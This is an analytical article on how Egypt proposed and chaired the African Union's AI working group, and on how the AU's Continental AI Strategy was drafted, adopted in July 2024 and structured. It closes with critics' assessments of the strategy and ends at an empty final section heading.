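# Egypt's role in African Union AI governance and the Continental AI Strategy

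## The African Union's institutions and the working group Egypt proposed in 2019

In October 2019 Egypt asked the communications ministers of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states, to set up a working group on artificial intelligence. Egypt went on to chair the group, and in July 2024 the AU adopted a Continental AI Strategy, with actions planned for 2025 to 2030. Accounts differ on who led the work on the strategy. Egypt's foreign minister credited Egypt, according to Ahram Online's *AI key to promoting int'l cooperation* (2025), whereas the acknowledgement in the AU's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) credits Amani Abou-Zeid, a commissioner in the AU's secretariat.

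Part of the disagreement comes from how the AU makes digital policy. A policy passes through several bodies before the Union adopts it, and a government can lead at one stage without leading at the others.

### How the AU makes a digital policy

The AU Commission, the Union's permanent secretariat, drafts policy texts, usually with outside organisations. Its commissioners and staff serve the Union, not their home governments. Officials from the member states then review the draft in an experts' session, and their ministers meet directly afterwards as the Specialized Technical Committee on Communication and ICT, or communications ministers' committee. The committee sends its conclusions to the Executive Council, which also consists of ministers, usually foreign ministers. A text becomes AU policy when the Council endorses it.

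The communications ministers' committee is based on Articles 14 to 16 of the AU's Constitutive Act. The African Union's *Experts' Session Working Document* (2019) lists the committee's functions, which include approving projects and programmes, following up on decisions, and approving frameworks that bring national policies and regulations closer together. The committee meets only every two years. Between sessions, a Bureau of five states, one from each region of the continent, runs its business.

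The Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa, a general plan for 2020 to 2030, followed this procedure. The Commission developed it with the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the African Development Bank, the World Bank and others, and experts discussed the draft in October 2019. The African Union's *Ministerial Report* (2019) records that the ministers praised the draft but wanted more time, so they kept it open for comments until 8 November and gave the Commission until 15 November to finish it. The Executive Council endorsed the strategy early in 2020.

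The Council's endorsement does not bring funding. In the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialised Technical Committees* of February 2020, the Council stressed that what it was approving should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the Union, and recalled the previous year's moratorium on new bodies and offices. It repeated both points two years later in the *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees*, and told the committees to stop adopting structures or budgets that the Union's policy organs had not considered. A ministers' committee could therefore ask for a working group on AI, but could not give it a budget or a permanent place in the AU.

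Governments then decide what to do with a continental policy. The AU uses the word "domestication" for turning a continental text into national strategies, laws and institutions. The Commission offered the assessment tools in the digital strategy for member states to use "at their discretion", and it often does not learn whether they have done anything. When the Bureau met in Tunis in March 2019, with Ethiopia in the chair, its members regretted the lack of updates from governments on key projects. They also heard of late payments by partners, a recruitment freeze and a budget process that had left out some decisions. Progress is slow even on treaties. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data at Malabo in 2014, and five years later the communications ministers were still asking governments to speed up ratification.

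### The Sharm El Sheikh session of October 2019

The third session of the communications ministers' committee opened at Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, on 22 October 2019. Experts met for three days and ministers for two. The ministerial report lists 38 participating member states. Egypt Today (2019) counted 37 states but only 11 communications ministers, so most governments must have sent somebody more junior.

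Amr Talaat, Egypt's Minister of Communications and Information Technology, gave the keynote address. He spoke of the transforming power of AI and called for an African expert working group to develop a common African approach to it. He also called for a capacity-building framework to help Africans adopt AI in pursuit of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The idea seems to have come from Egypt, not the Commission. The 66-page working document given to the experts had headings on postal services, cybersecurity, internet governance and the AU's media awards, but none on AI.

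On 26 October the ministers issued the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019). In paragraph 15 they asked for a working group on AI, "based on existing initiatives" and in collaboration with African institutions, to study three things:

- the creation of a common African stance on AI;
- the development of an Africa-wide framework for capacity building;
- the establishment of an AI think tank, which would assess and recommend joint projects in line with the Sustainable Development Goals and Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan.

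The think tank is missing from the official summary of Talaat's speech. Either the note-taker left it out or somebody added it during the drafting.

The ministers gave the working group a thin mandate. They addressed the AI paragraph to member states rather than the Commission, and in it they named no chair or members, set no deadline, and requested neither a report nor an AI strategy. They were much more exact about data policy in the same declaration, directing the Commission to develop a continental framework and submit it to the committee's next session, in 2021. The AI paragraph also looks hurried, since its fourth item commends Zimbabwe for funding the first edition of an "Africa Factbook", which has nothing to do with AI.

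Soon after the session, Golestan Radwan, Talaat's adviser on AI, told the Cairo ICT conference that the group would develop the first unified AI strategy for the continent, Egypt Independent reported. She named data protection, AI ethics and human capacity building as areas in which Africa needed a single voice. The plan for a strategy reflected Egypt's broader reading of the mandate. The ministers' declaration called for a common stance, which could well take the form of a strategy, but they had not spelled that out.

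Egypt later made the same ambition an official goal. The *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), from Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence, includes proposing an AU working group and producing a unified African AI strategy among its goals for the first phase, 2020 to 2022, although Egypt had already proposed the group before the document was published. The strategy sets two matching goals for the League of Arab States, where Egypt had moved just as quickly. DataGuidance's *Egypt*, a short legal news item, reports that the Egyptian ministry announced on 18 December 2019 that Arab telecommunications ministers had adopted its proposal for an Arab AI team. The African group was thus part of a regional policy that Egypt was pursuing in both organisations. In his foreword to the national strategy, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi wrote of "adopting and leading strong stances" on AI ethics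 within both.

### Three different chairs

In these years Egypt chaired the African Union, the Bureau of the communications ministers' committee and the AU Working Group on AI. The three posts are easy to confuse but carried very different powers.

Sisi was Chairperson of the African Union in 2019, a one-year post held by a head of state. The ministers thanked him under that title at the end of the Sharm El Sheikh declaration. Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa succeeded him in February 2020 and, ITWeb reported, called for an Africa AI Forum in his acceptance speech. The records of the Sharm El Sheikh session show no connection between Sisi's chairmanship and the AI proposal except that both date from 2019, though the post is unlikely to have hurt Egypt's standing at the session.

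Egypt, as a state, chaired the Bureau from 2019 to 2021. The official report suggests an arrangement between regions rather than the contest implied by Egypt Today's wording, that Egypt "won the presidency". According to the official report, Central Africa ceded the chair to the North for two years, and the northern states nominated Egypt. Ethiopia, an eastern state, had held the post before, so Central Africa was presumably giving up its turn. Central Africa regained the chair in October 2021, when the Republic of Congo took over, as the African Union's *Déclaration du CTS-CTIC 2021* (2021) records. North Africa had not yet settled which of its states would sit on the new Bureau.

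How Egypt came to chair the Working Group is much less clear. The ministers elected a Bureau at Sharm El Sheikh, and their report lists its members by state, but neither the report nor the declaration records a vote or nomination for chair of the AI group. Egypt most likely became chair because nobody else was in a position to run the group. It had proposed the group, convened the first meeting in its own capital within six weeks, and chaired the Bureau at the time. This would date its chairmanship from December 2019, but that is an inference, as no dated appointment has come to light. Later sources describe Egypt as chair, including Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance* in November 2024.

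Two Egyptian officials may have personally held the post of chair. According to *Golestan Radwan* (2023), a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Radwan "championed and led" working groups in both the AU and the League of Arab States. Leading a group does not necessarily mean chairing it, and the biography gives no dates. By August 2023 she had left the ministry to become chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme.

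The other is Amr Safwat, who manages relations with African organisations at Egypt's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT). His profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Amr Farouk Safwat*, lists him as the current chair of the Working Group. He had already chaired the Experts' Bureau of the communications ministers' committee from 2019 to 2021, as well as the organising committee of the Sharm El Sheikh session, where ministers asked for the group. He stayed at MCIT throughout. The profile also mentions preparations for a conference in 2025, so Safwat's chairmanship probably followed Radwan's leadership, though no source gives the date of a handover.

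That continuity also explains how Egypt kept leading the AI Working Group after it lost the Bureau chair. Under the committee's rules of procedure, the Bureau chair rotates among regions every two years, but the ministers wrote no such rule for the Working Group.

### The Working Group's meetings to early 2023

The group first met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* outlines the agenda, which covered an African strategy for AI and a unified African position, "following Egypt's proposal for the same". Participants compared the approaches of Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt, and discussed tools that might support AI on the continent, including an AI observatory and an indicator of countries' readiness. These five countries, out of the AU's 55 members, are the closest thing to a membership list for the early group, though other states may have attended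 without presenting anything.

The Covid-19 pandemic began before the Working Group could meet again, and the Bureau, chaired by Egypt, met in May 2020 to deal with it. The Working Group next met in February 2021, more than a year after its previous meeting and this time online.

The working group then met in Cairo again, at the Sultan Hussein Kamel Palace. Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group* gives the venue but not the exact date, which remains unknown. The magazine printed the story next to one about a grant signed at the US–Africa Leaders Summit of December 2022, which suggests the meeting took place in late 2022 or early 2023.

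Sources number these meetings inconsistently. DataGuidance called the December 2019 gathering the group's first session. Intelligent CIO Africa called it the "first consultative meeting" and the online meeting of February 2021 the first meeting, so it labelled the group's third meeting the "second". AU procedure may explain the change. The Executive Council did not consider the ministers' report from Sharm El Sheikh until February 2020, so the December 2019 meeting could have counted as a preliminary consultation and the February 2021 meeting as the formal start. However, no official seems to have given this reason, and the organisers may simply have restarted the count after the long break.

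In October 2021, between the Working Group's online meeting and its return to Cairo, the communications ministers told the AU Commission to pursue a continental AI strategy. This decision mattered more for the eventual strategy than the meetings did. The instruction was one of eleven items in the ministers' declaration, which does not mention the Working Group, although the ministers had asked member states to form a group in 2019. After the 2021 decision, the Commission and the Working Group were on separate tracks, and when the group met in Cairo again, its aims still included "crafting an African AI strategy".

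### The Common Africa Position Paper

According to Intelligent CIO Africa, the main product of the first two meetings was a Common Africa Position Paper on the Priority Areas of Africa towards AI. If so, it addressed the first of the three tasks from Sharm El Sheikh, which was to develop a common stance. Its text does not appear to be publicly available, so it is unclear which priorities it set or who endorsed them. It may have covered the areas Radwan listed, which were data protection, ethics and capacity building, but this is a guess.

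Its status is just as uncertain. It was probably a working paper by the Working Group, although the title sounds like a position of the whole Union, which would normally need the approval of the AU's policy organs. The ministers' declaration of October 2021, eight months after the online meeting, does not mention such a paper. The Working Group's goals at the next Cairo meeting still included creating a common stance on AI, so its members cannot have thought the matter was settled. The accounts of these meetings do not report a finished capacity-building framework or a think tank, the group's other two tasks.

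### Who set the group up

The AU Commission later described the group's origins without mentioning Egypt. In the African Union's notice for public consultations, *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), the Commission wrote that it had "established and operationalized" a Working Group on AI, made up of member states and pan-African organisations, to support and guide the strategy. According to the notice, this happened after the Executive Council endorsed the Conceptual Framework, an outline of the strategy that the communications ministers had approved in November 2023.

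Taken literally, that would mean the group was founded more than four years after its first meeting in Cairo. It is also hard to reconcile with the African Union's earlier page about the draft of the Conceptual Framework, which described the work as "in line with the objectives of the AU Working Group on AI". The group therefore existed, and had objectives, before the Council's endorsement. The Commission may have reconvened Egypt's group in 2024 with a wider membership and counted that as founding it, which would fit the notice's mention of pan-African organisations. It may also have set up a new body under the old name. Either way, Egypt can be credited with the 2019 proposal and the early Cairo meetings, but these do not establish who belonged to the group that guided the drafting in 2024.

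## How the strategy was drafted and adopted, 2021 to 2024

By late 2021 the AU Commission had instructions to pursue a continental AI strategy, and the Working Group that Egypt chaired still planned to produce its own. Other African bodies also wrote about AI in these years, and one called its text a continental strategy.

### Other African work on AI

In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that oversees the African Charter on human rights, adopted Resolution 473 on AI, robotics and other new technologies. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the resolution calls on governments to keep AI compatible with the rights in the Charter and under human control, and calls for human control of AI to become a human rights principle in its own right. The Commission also undertook to study what standards this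 would need.

Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that is separate from the AU, drew up an AI for Africa Blueprint with several partners. The blueprint covers skills, infrastructure, networking, regulation and moving AI from the laboratory to the market. Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa later contributed to the AU's strategy.

AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, came closest to writing a rival text. It works with a panel of ten experts on emerging technologies, which the head of the AU Commission appointed in 2016. Together they published a report on AI and economic development in 2021 and a white paper on regulating and adopting AI, which is dated June 2023 but came out in April 2024. AUDA-NEPAD (2024) called the white paper a "Continental Strategy" and proposed an AU fund for AI of $100 million over five years, with 70% of the money for start-ups. Egypt had little to do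 with the white paper. One of the ten panel members, Shireen Assem, worked at an Egyptian institute for agricultural research, and the list of 27 other experts and researchers includes nobody from Egypt.

In February 2024, AUDA-NEPAD drafted a roadmap for 2024 to 2033 subtitled "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI", a more modest claim than the white paper's. The roadmap's summary repeats much of the white paper's, and its list of abbreviations still includes ACSA. The white paper used ACSA for "African Union Artificial Intelligence Continental Strategy for Africa", but the roadmap uses it for its own title, which the letters do not fit. It looks as if the agency renamed its strategy a roadmap, probably because the communications ministers had by then approved the Commission's outline for the official strategy.

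### From outline to adoption

That outline was the Conceptual Framework, which defined the key elements of the future strategy. The communications ministers' committee approved it at a session in Addis Ababa. The African Union's *Report of the STC on Communication and ICT (CCITC-5)* (2024) dates the session to 20–23 November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its 44th session, on 14 and 15 February 2024, and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. The African Union's decision on the ministerial committees' reports repeated its usual condition about costs and gave the Commission no new money for this work.

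The AU probably hurried because of the UN's calendar. It wanted the strategy to count as an African contribution to the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024 and to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments were negotiating for the summit.

The first known event after the Council's order was a dialogue on AI governance in Paris in March between the AU side and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Eight months later, in an article on the follow-up meeting in Egypt, Daily News Egypt reported that the dialogue had provided "critical support" for African countries in drafting the strategy. The timing fits, since a first full draft was ready by May. But the strategy's own account of its history doesn't mention the Paris meeting, and its list of contributors includes nobody from the OECD. The meeting may well have helped the officials who attended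 without having much effect on the text.

In April the Commission held online consultations on four topics: the benefits of AI for Africa, its risks and ethics, the capabilities that Africa needs to build, and cooperation within and beyond the continent. The strategy says that the Commission built on the outcome of these consultations.

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the text sent out for validation, followed in May. It was clearly written in a hurry. The summary refers to sixteen policy recommendations and then to fourteen action areas. The draft sets the midterm review for 2007, presumably meaning 2027, and has a placeholder, "ZZZ million", for the cost of the regional programmes. The final text corrects the review date but gives no cost.

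Ministers endorsed the strategy at an extraordinary online session on 11–13 June. Without that session, the text would have had to wait until late 2025. The African Union's press release *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) reports that more than 130 ministers and experts attended and that the endorsement was unanimous. By then, Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, chaired the Bureau. Egypt had given up that post in 2021, so any influence it had in June came through its own delegation, the Working Group or informal contacts.

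The Executive Council then adopted the strategy at its 45th session in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July (African Union, *Decisions*, 2024). It probably did so on the 18th, because commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid said in an interview on Friday 19 July that the Council had approved the strategy "yesterday" (CGTN, *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement*, 2024). She told reporters at a briefing the same day that the strategy had already gone to the United Nations to explain Africa's position (Arthur-Mensah, *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*, Ghana News Agency, 2024).

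Some sources give June or August instead, partly because of the AU's own publications. In the headline of its June press release, the AU wrote that ministers "adopt" the strategy, but it explained further down that the text still had to go to the Executive Council in July "for consideration and adoption". The AU published the strategy in August, and its web page for the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is dated 9 August, although the page also correctly gives July as the month the Council endorsed the text.

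### What Egyptian ministers have said

Three Egyptian ministers have claimed a leading part in this work for their country, in increasingly strong terms.

In November 2024, at the end of the second dialogue with the OECD, communications minister Amr Talaat traced the strategy to Egypt's 2019 call for a working group. Egypt had since led a coalition of about 20 African countries in drafting a strategy on the safe use of AI, with priority for ethics and "data neutrality", Daily News Egypt reported. At an event in Japan in August 2025, planning minister Rania Al-Mashat said Egypt had played a "pioneering role" in formulating the strategy, according to Egypt's Ministry of Planning, Economic Development, and International Cooperation, in *During an event on governance in the digital transformation era* (2025). She also dated the strategy's launch to August 2024, the month it was published. Foreign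 minister Badr Abdelatty made the broadest claim in a November 2025 speech, saying that Egypt had led the development of both the AU's strategy and a unified Arab one, according to Ahram Online, whose account does not mention the partner countries.

These are summaries by a newspaper or a ministry's press office, partly of speeches that were probably in Arabic, so the exact verbs are weak evidence. "Led the development" could mean that Egypt started the work, that it ran the group of experts, or that its officials wrote the text. The AU's documents support some of these readings much more strongly than others.

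### Whom the strategy credits

In the acknowledgements, the African Union credits the strategy's preparation to the "leadership and guidance" of Abou-Zeid; Kamugisha Kazaura, her director for infrastructure and energy; and Waleed Hamdi, who headed the Commission's information society division. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, oversaw the coordination of the AU's technical team. The Commission also thanks UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, for technical support. In the May draft, it had thanked UNESCO for financial support as well, so at least some of the funding for the drafting must have come from outside the AU.

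About 45 other people are listed as contributors. They come from the Commission's departments, AUDA-NEPAD, the human rights commission, the AU's police cooperation body, regional economic communities, the African Development Bank, Smart Africa and two UN agencies. Eleven come from the AU Working Group on AI, more than from any other body on the list. One of them, Amr Safwat of Egypt's communications ministry, is listed fourth, with no title, country or indication that he chaired the group. The list doesn't include the others' nationalities either, so it can't be used to confirm Talaat's figure of about 20 countries. It doesn't contradict that figure, because a group of 20 states could easily have sent comments through 11 people.

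The list also includes Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, with no institution beside their names. They may have been consultants, who often write much of a document like this, but the acknowledgements do not specify what anyone on the list wrote.

According to the strategy's introduction, the AU Commission developed the text with "guidance and support" from a task force. The task force included the Working Group, the Commission's departments, AUDA-NEPAD, specialised AU institutions, regional communities, pan-African organisations, UNESCO and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The May draft describes the same arrangement in almost the same words.

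The Commission wrote this list itself, and secretariats usually put their own commissioner first, so the acknowledgements could understate what the Working Group did. Eleven named contributors is a substantial number, and the list would look the same if the group's members had supplied whole passages. But this is the AU's official account of who did the work, and it does not mention Egypt's government.

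Abou-Zeid is Egyptian, but she led the work as an AU commissioner, so it was not a contribution by Egypt as a state, just as Amazouz's work was not a contribution by her home country. Abou-Zeid's nationality can make the two accounts look closer than they are. None of the three ministers appears to have based Egypt's claim on her.

### What changed between May and July

If Egypt or the Working Group strongly influenced the last stage, the differences between the African Union's May draft and the final text might show it. One of the many differences favours the group's version of events. The May draft said that the 2019 session at Sharm El Sheikh had asked the Commission to set up the Working Group, while the final text says that the session asked the member states, as the ministers' declaration had said. A member of the Working Group would have had good reason to make this correction, but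 the new wording follows the declaration closely, and anyone with a copy could have supplied it. Both versions mention Egypt in this passage only as the place where the ministers met.

Egypt's own profile shrank. The May draft named it in three places in the main text as a country with something to show:

- in a review of national AI strategies, with Benin, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal;
- as one of four countries where start-ups were growing especially fast;
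- as one of five countries whose experience with AI strategies could help others.

The final text drops the mentions of start-ups and of helpful experience. It moves the review to an annex, where Egypt's entry is the same apart from punctuation. Algeria gained an entry there, Morocco a paragraph on its AI institute, Rwanda a sentence about its technology centre, and Mauritania and Tanzania a place among the countries taking steps towards an AI policy. These governments seem to have asked for the additions. If Egypt asked for anything about itself, it did not get it. The deleted passages also named other countries, so the cuts probably reflected tact among member states and were not aimed at Egypt.

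Another change gave the Commission more influence. The draft proposed an African Alliance on AI, a political bloc of high-level representatives that would lead Africa's part in global debates. The final text gives that role to the Commission and replaces the alliance with a coordination mechanism that the Commission oversees. An alliance led by governments would presumably have suited Egypt's ambitions better.

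The May draft also proposed a regional AI observatory and an African AI readiness index, which resemble two ideas from the Working Group's first meeting. The final strategy kept the index but assigned most of the observatory's tasks to an advisory board. The resemblance to the group's ideas is the clearest sign of them in the text, but it is weak evidence because observatories and readiness indices were common in AI policy by 2024. The strategy itself cites an existing African observatory, a readiness index from Oxford Insights and UNESCO's method for assessing readiness.

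The final text is also more cautious on rights. It removes a recommendation to regulate AI-based surveillance, especially where it hampers groups that defend other people's rights, though it still names unlawful surveillance as a risk. The summary no longer lists ethnic minorities among the people at risk of discrimination, or freedom of expression among AI's possible benefits. A warning about threats to "democratic sovereignty" now refers to "national sovereignty" instead. Many governments, including Egypt's, could have wanted these edits, and neither version shows which ones did. Only the member states' comments on the draft or the task force's minutes could settle that.

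### Starting, chairing and writing

The strongest evidence is for Egypt's role in starting the process. The strategy's account of its own history begins with the 2019 session at which Talaat made his proposal. But that proposal did not lead directly to the adopted text, since the ministers later gave the Commission the task of pursuing a strategy.

Egypt's chairmanship of the Working Group is also well supported, but by sources other than the strategy, which names Safwat without identifying the chair. The group advised on the text through the task force. The published documents do not separate the chair's contribution from anyone else's, so it is unknown how much Egypt's position as chair added to that advice.

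The AU's documents do not support the claim that Egypt wrote the strategy or directed those who did. They name the Commission as the author in both May and July. Talaat's statement could still be close to the truth if he was describing the Working Group, since Egypt led a group of African countries that set out to craft a strategy. But the Commission wrote the text that the Executive Council adopted in Accra.

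## What the strategy asks of governments and the African Union

The strategy that ministers adopted in Accra is a policy rather than a treaty. No state signed or ratified it, and governments are not legally required to follow it. The African Union leaves its members with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for incorporating it into national policy, which they are supposed to do by writing and implementing national AI strategies. The strategy's call for action contains seven requests for the AU Commission, five for member states, and a few for companies and development partners.

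### A plan without legal force

Long-term strategies usually come before legislation and new institutions. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) compares the AU's strategy with the European Union's. The European Commission published its AI strategy in 2018, hinting that existing EU rules on safety and liability had gaps, and the EU's AI Act grew out of that. The paper finds no such route from the AU's strategy to a treaty or any softer common standard. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) is more hopeful and sees the strategy as the foundation for a binding regional instrument. The closest the strategy comes to this is a proposed instrument on sharing data across borders, but the AU does not specify whether it would be binding. A treaty would also have taken far longer than a strategy. The Malabo convention on cybersecurity took nine years to enter into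 force, in June 2023.

Even "domestication" has no clear meaning here. Yilma and Wodajo point out that domesticating a regional instrument normally involves passing laws. The AU asks only for national strategies in one passage, but in others it also asks governments to amend laws and create oversight bodies. A government could therefore publish a strategy, pass no legislation and reasonably claim to have done what the AU asked.

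Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the strategy's main purpose was to govern AI in Africa. They cite a speech in Accra in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, told ministers on the Executive Council that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments" in UN negotiations. According to Yilma and Wodajo, the Council then asked member states to support the implementation of both texts, to have their diplomats at the UN argue for the compact, and to promote the strategy in global talks on AI. Two of these three requests concern diplomacy, which supports their view. But the strategy's schedule runs to 2030, which suggests that the AU wanted more than a position for a summit in September 2024.

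### Five focus areas, or six

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: benefiting from AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within and beyond Africa, and attracting investment. The body adds a sixth, an inclusive governance and regulatory framework, which the summary includes under reducing risks. The mismatch probably comes from hasty editing. It makes little difference, since governance is the first of the fifteen action areas.

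The AU does not group the action areas, but they sort fairly easily into four:

- rules, which cover governance, ethical principles, technical standards for safety and security, and information integrity, including teaching people to judge what they see online;
- use of AI in public services, in priority sectors such as farming and health, in established companies and in start-ups;
- capabilities, meaning data and computing, skills, and research;
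- money and diplomacy, which take in investment, cooperation among African states, a larger part in global AI governance, and partnerships with the rest of the world.

The AU lists more than 100 actions under these headings, without ranking them. They range from early-warning systems for floods and droughts to a web portal for AI events.

### Governance, starting with existing laws

The African Union says governments should begin by enacting and applying laws that already bear on AI, including those on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori therefore expect data protection and governance laws to play a key role in regulating AI.

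This first step assumes that countries already have laws they can apply to AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. About a third of the continent's governments therefore have to write a data protection law before they can apply one to AI.

Next, governments should look for gaps in their rules. The AU suggests labour protection for gig workers, standards for buying AI with public money, and approval rules for AI used as a medical device. Governments should base national AI strategies on open public consultations. The AU also calls for assessments of how AI systems affect people and for continuing research led by Africans.

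For enforcement, the AU proposes independent national institutions to oversee the use of AI and offer redress to people whose rights it violates. It also proposes transparency registers, which would be public lists of the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, and any incidents, with instructions for making a complaint.

The Continental AI Strategy proposes two continental boards. An Advisory Board on AI would study approaches to governance, give governments technical help and train policymakers. An independent AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to develop new, large-scale systems with potentially significant effects on African societies. The AU does not give the Ethics Board the power to refuse an application, so its review would not amount to licensing. The AU also does not define "large-scale" or explain why a developer would apply. The strategy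 describes the lack of computers powerful enough to train large models as one of Africa's main barriers. Most such systems will therefore come from companies on other continents, where an AU board has no authority.

The same weakness affects more ordinary uses of AI. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), a paper on Nigerian financial technology, notes that no continental standard specifies how to evaluate an AI tool before a financial firm deploys it. No mechanism requires governments to write one.

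### Safety and security

The African Union explains safe and secure AI mostly in terms of security, meaning that intruders cannot get in, data does not leak, and operators find and fix breaches quickly. Its list of threats is broader and includes fraud, illegal surveillance, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and military systems that help start a conflict by wrongly predicting one.

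The Continental AI Strategy proposes a centre of excellence to analyse risks to the digital space, political systems and critical infrastructure, but does not specify who would choose or fund it. The AU Commission is to host an annual conference on AI safety and security and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. Member states are to develop "agile" rules for advanced AI systems.

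Segun and colleagues welcome these provisions but find little emphasis on technical measures, such as reliable systems for detecting misinformation. The criticism comes partly from an insider, since Rachel Adams, the paper's second author, is a listed contributor to the strategy. The organisation she heads, the Global Center on AI Governance, claimed a "pivotal role" in shaping the strategy in *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024). Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, adds that the AU endorses transparency without working out how to achieve it, and that it gives no practical guidance on counterterrorism, although extremist groups have begun experimenting with AI.

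Most governments would start from very little. Segun and colleagues report that a global index found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Researchers collected that data between 2021 and 2023, before the strategy was adopted, so it can't be used to judge the strategy's results.

### Timetable and monitoring

After preparations in 2024, the first phase covers 2025 and 2026. In those two years the African Union wants work to begin on everything, with most attention to governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. The advisory board and the centres of excellence are also due by the end of 2026. A review follows in 2027, and a second phase, devoted to "core projects", starts in 2028.

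The Commission is also supposed to write a five-year implementation plan that allows for differences between countries. The strategy leaves many of the hard decisions about who does what, and in which order, to that plan.

To track progress, the AU plans an African AI readiness index and an online dashboard. Governments would evaluate their own work, and the index would follow the priorities each country sets in its national AI strategy, so it would have little to measure in a country without one. The overwhelming majority of African states have no such strategy, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). A poor score would carry no penalty, though some ministers may dislike being ranked below a neighbour.

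### Money

The strategy contains no budget and no estimate of its total cost. The African Union argues that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment in AI, so that the continent controls its own capabilities. Its fundraising plans still depend partly on outsiders. They include a financing strategy, two forums between 2025 and 2030, and a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine development funds with private and philanthropic money.

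An AU project on AI would probably need foreign money even if every African government supported it. At the Accra session that adopted the strategy, the Executive Council approved a 2025 budget of $608 million for the whole Union. According to the African Union's record of the decisions, international partners were to supply 58% of the total and 77.5% of the programme budget. The Council also capped member states' assessed contributions at $200 million, citing the state of the world economy.

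National budgets may not fill the funding gap. Kimumwe, writing for the digital policy organisation CIPESA, found that most African countries that have or are preparing an AI strategy provide no budget or cost estimate for it. Kenya estimated that its strategy would cost 152 billion shillings over five years, but Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 national budget.

### Criticism, and what can be said in reply

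Some critics think the strategy also depends on outsiders for its ideas. Yilma and Wodajo find that much of the text follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. The strategy recommends considering "emerging best practices" abroad, citing the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a UK regulation on AI. Yilma and Wodajo note that Canada had not enacted its act and the UK had not formally introduced such a regulation. They blame a rushed and opaque drafting process.

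*An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Kenya, warns of unequal partnerships in which foreign supporters end up defining African priorities. It also argues that the drafting took too little account of the most vulnerable users. The paper criticizes the number of AU documents on AI as well, since AUDA-NEPAD's white paper and roadmap cover much of the same ground and governments may pick different parts to follow.

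Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, reached a similar conclusion after analysing 99 AU policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. He found overlapping drafts, non-binding mandates and a risk that the AU's ambitions will exceed its institutions' capacity to enforce and fund them. But he also sees a logic in setting policy early. Nearly 600 million Africans lack electricity, and the AU uses plans like this one to attract resources and create new institutions.

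The best reply to the critics is that AU members differ too much for a single binding standard. A country with a working data protection authority could open a transparency register fairly soon, but one without reliable electricity has more urgent needs. The AU makes much the same argument in the strategy, where it promises to adapt its support to differences in power supply, broadband, skills, computing and data law.

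That answers the complaint about enforcement well, but not the complaints about money and priorities. The AU could have estimated the cost of its own boards, conference and index, and decided which should come first, without imposing anything on governments.

### What became of the three tasks from 2019

The Continental AI Strategy repeats in its introduction the three tasks that ministers set for the Working Group at Sharm El Sheikh, but does not report the results. Each task has some equivalent later in the text.

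| Task set in 2019 | Nearest equivalent in the strategy | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A common African stance on AI | The strategy itself, and workshops to agree positions before major global events | The AU Commission leads in global debates |
| An Africa-wide framework for capacity building | Separate training programmes, model curricula and competency frameworks | The AU, its agencies, regional bodies and governments share the work |
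| A think tank to assess and recommend joint projects | An advisory board, centres of excellence and an inventory of existing think tanks | The Commission compiles the inventory; the text names nobody for the rest |

The common stance fared best, because the strategy gives African governments a shared set of principles, beginning with "Local First", the idea that AI in Africa should above all address African problems. The strategy does not settle what governments should say in any particular negotiation, so the AU also wants the workshops.

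The Continental AI Strategy discusses capacity building at length. The AU wants training for teachers, civil servants, diplomats, members of parliament and its own staff, as well as several separate studies of which skills are missing. The strategy does not bring these plans into a single framework or put anyone in overall charge of them.

Little remains of the proposal for a think tank. The advisory board would study governance and help policymakers, while the centres of excellence would collect knowledge in their own fields. The AU still plans joint research programmes but has not assigned anyone to choose them. The inventory suggests that the Commission would rather connect Africa's existing think tanks than found a new one.

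The strategy gives the Working Group no continuing role, and its sections on implementation, monitoring and global governance do not mention the group. The AU does not dissolve the group, whose experts could still represent their governments in the coordination mechanism that the Commission is to oversee. Under the strategy, Egypt has the same responsibilities as every other member state, and chairing the Working Group gives it no extra authority.

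## Implementation and Egypt's claim to leadership since July 2024

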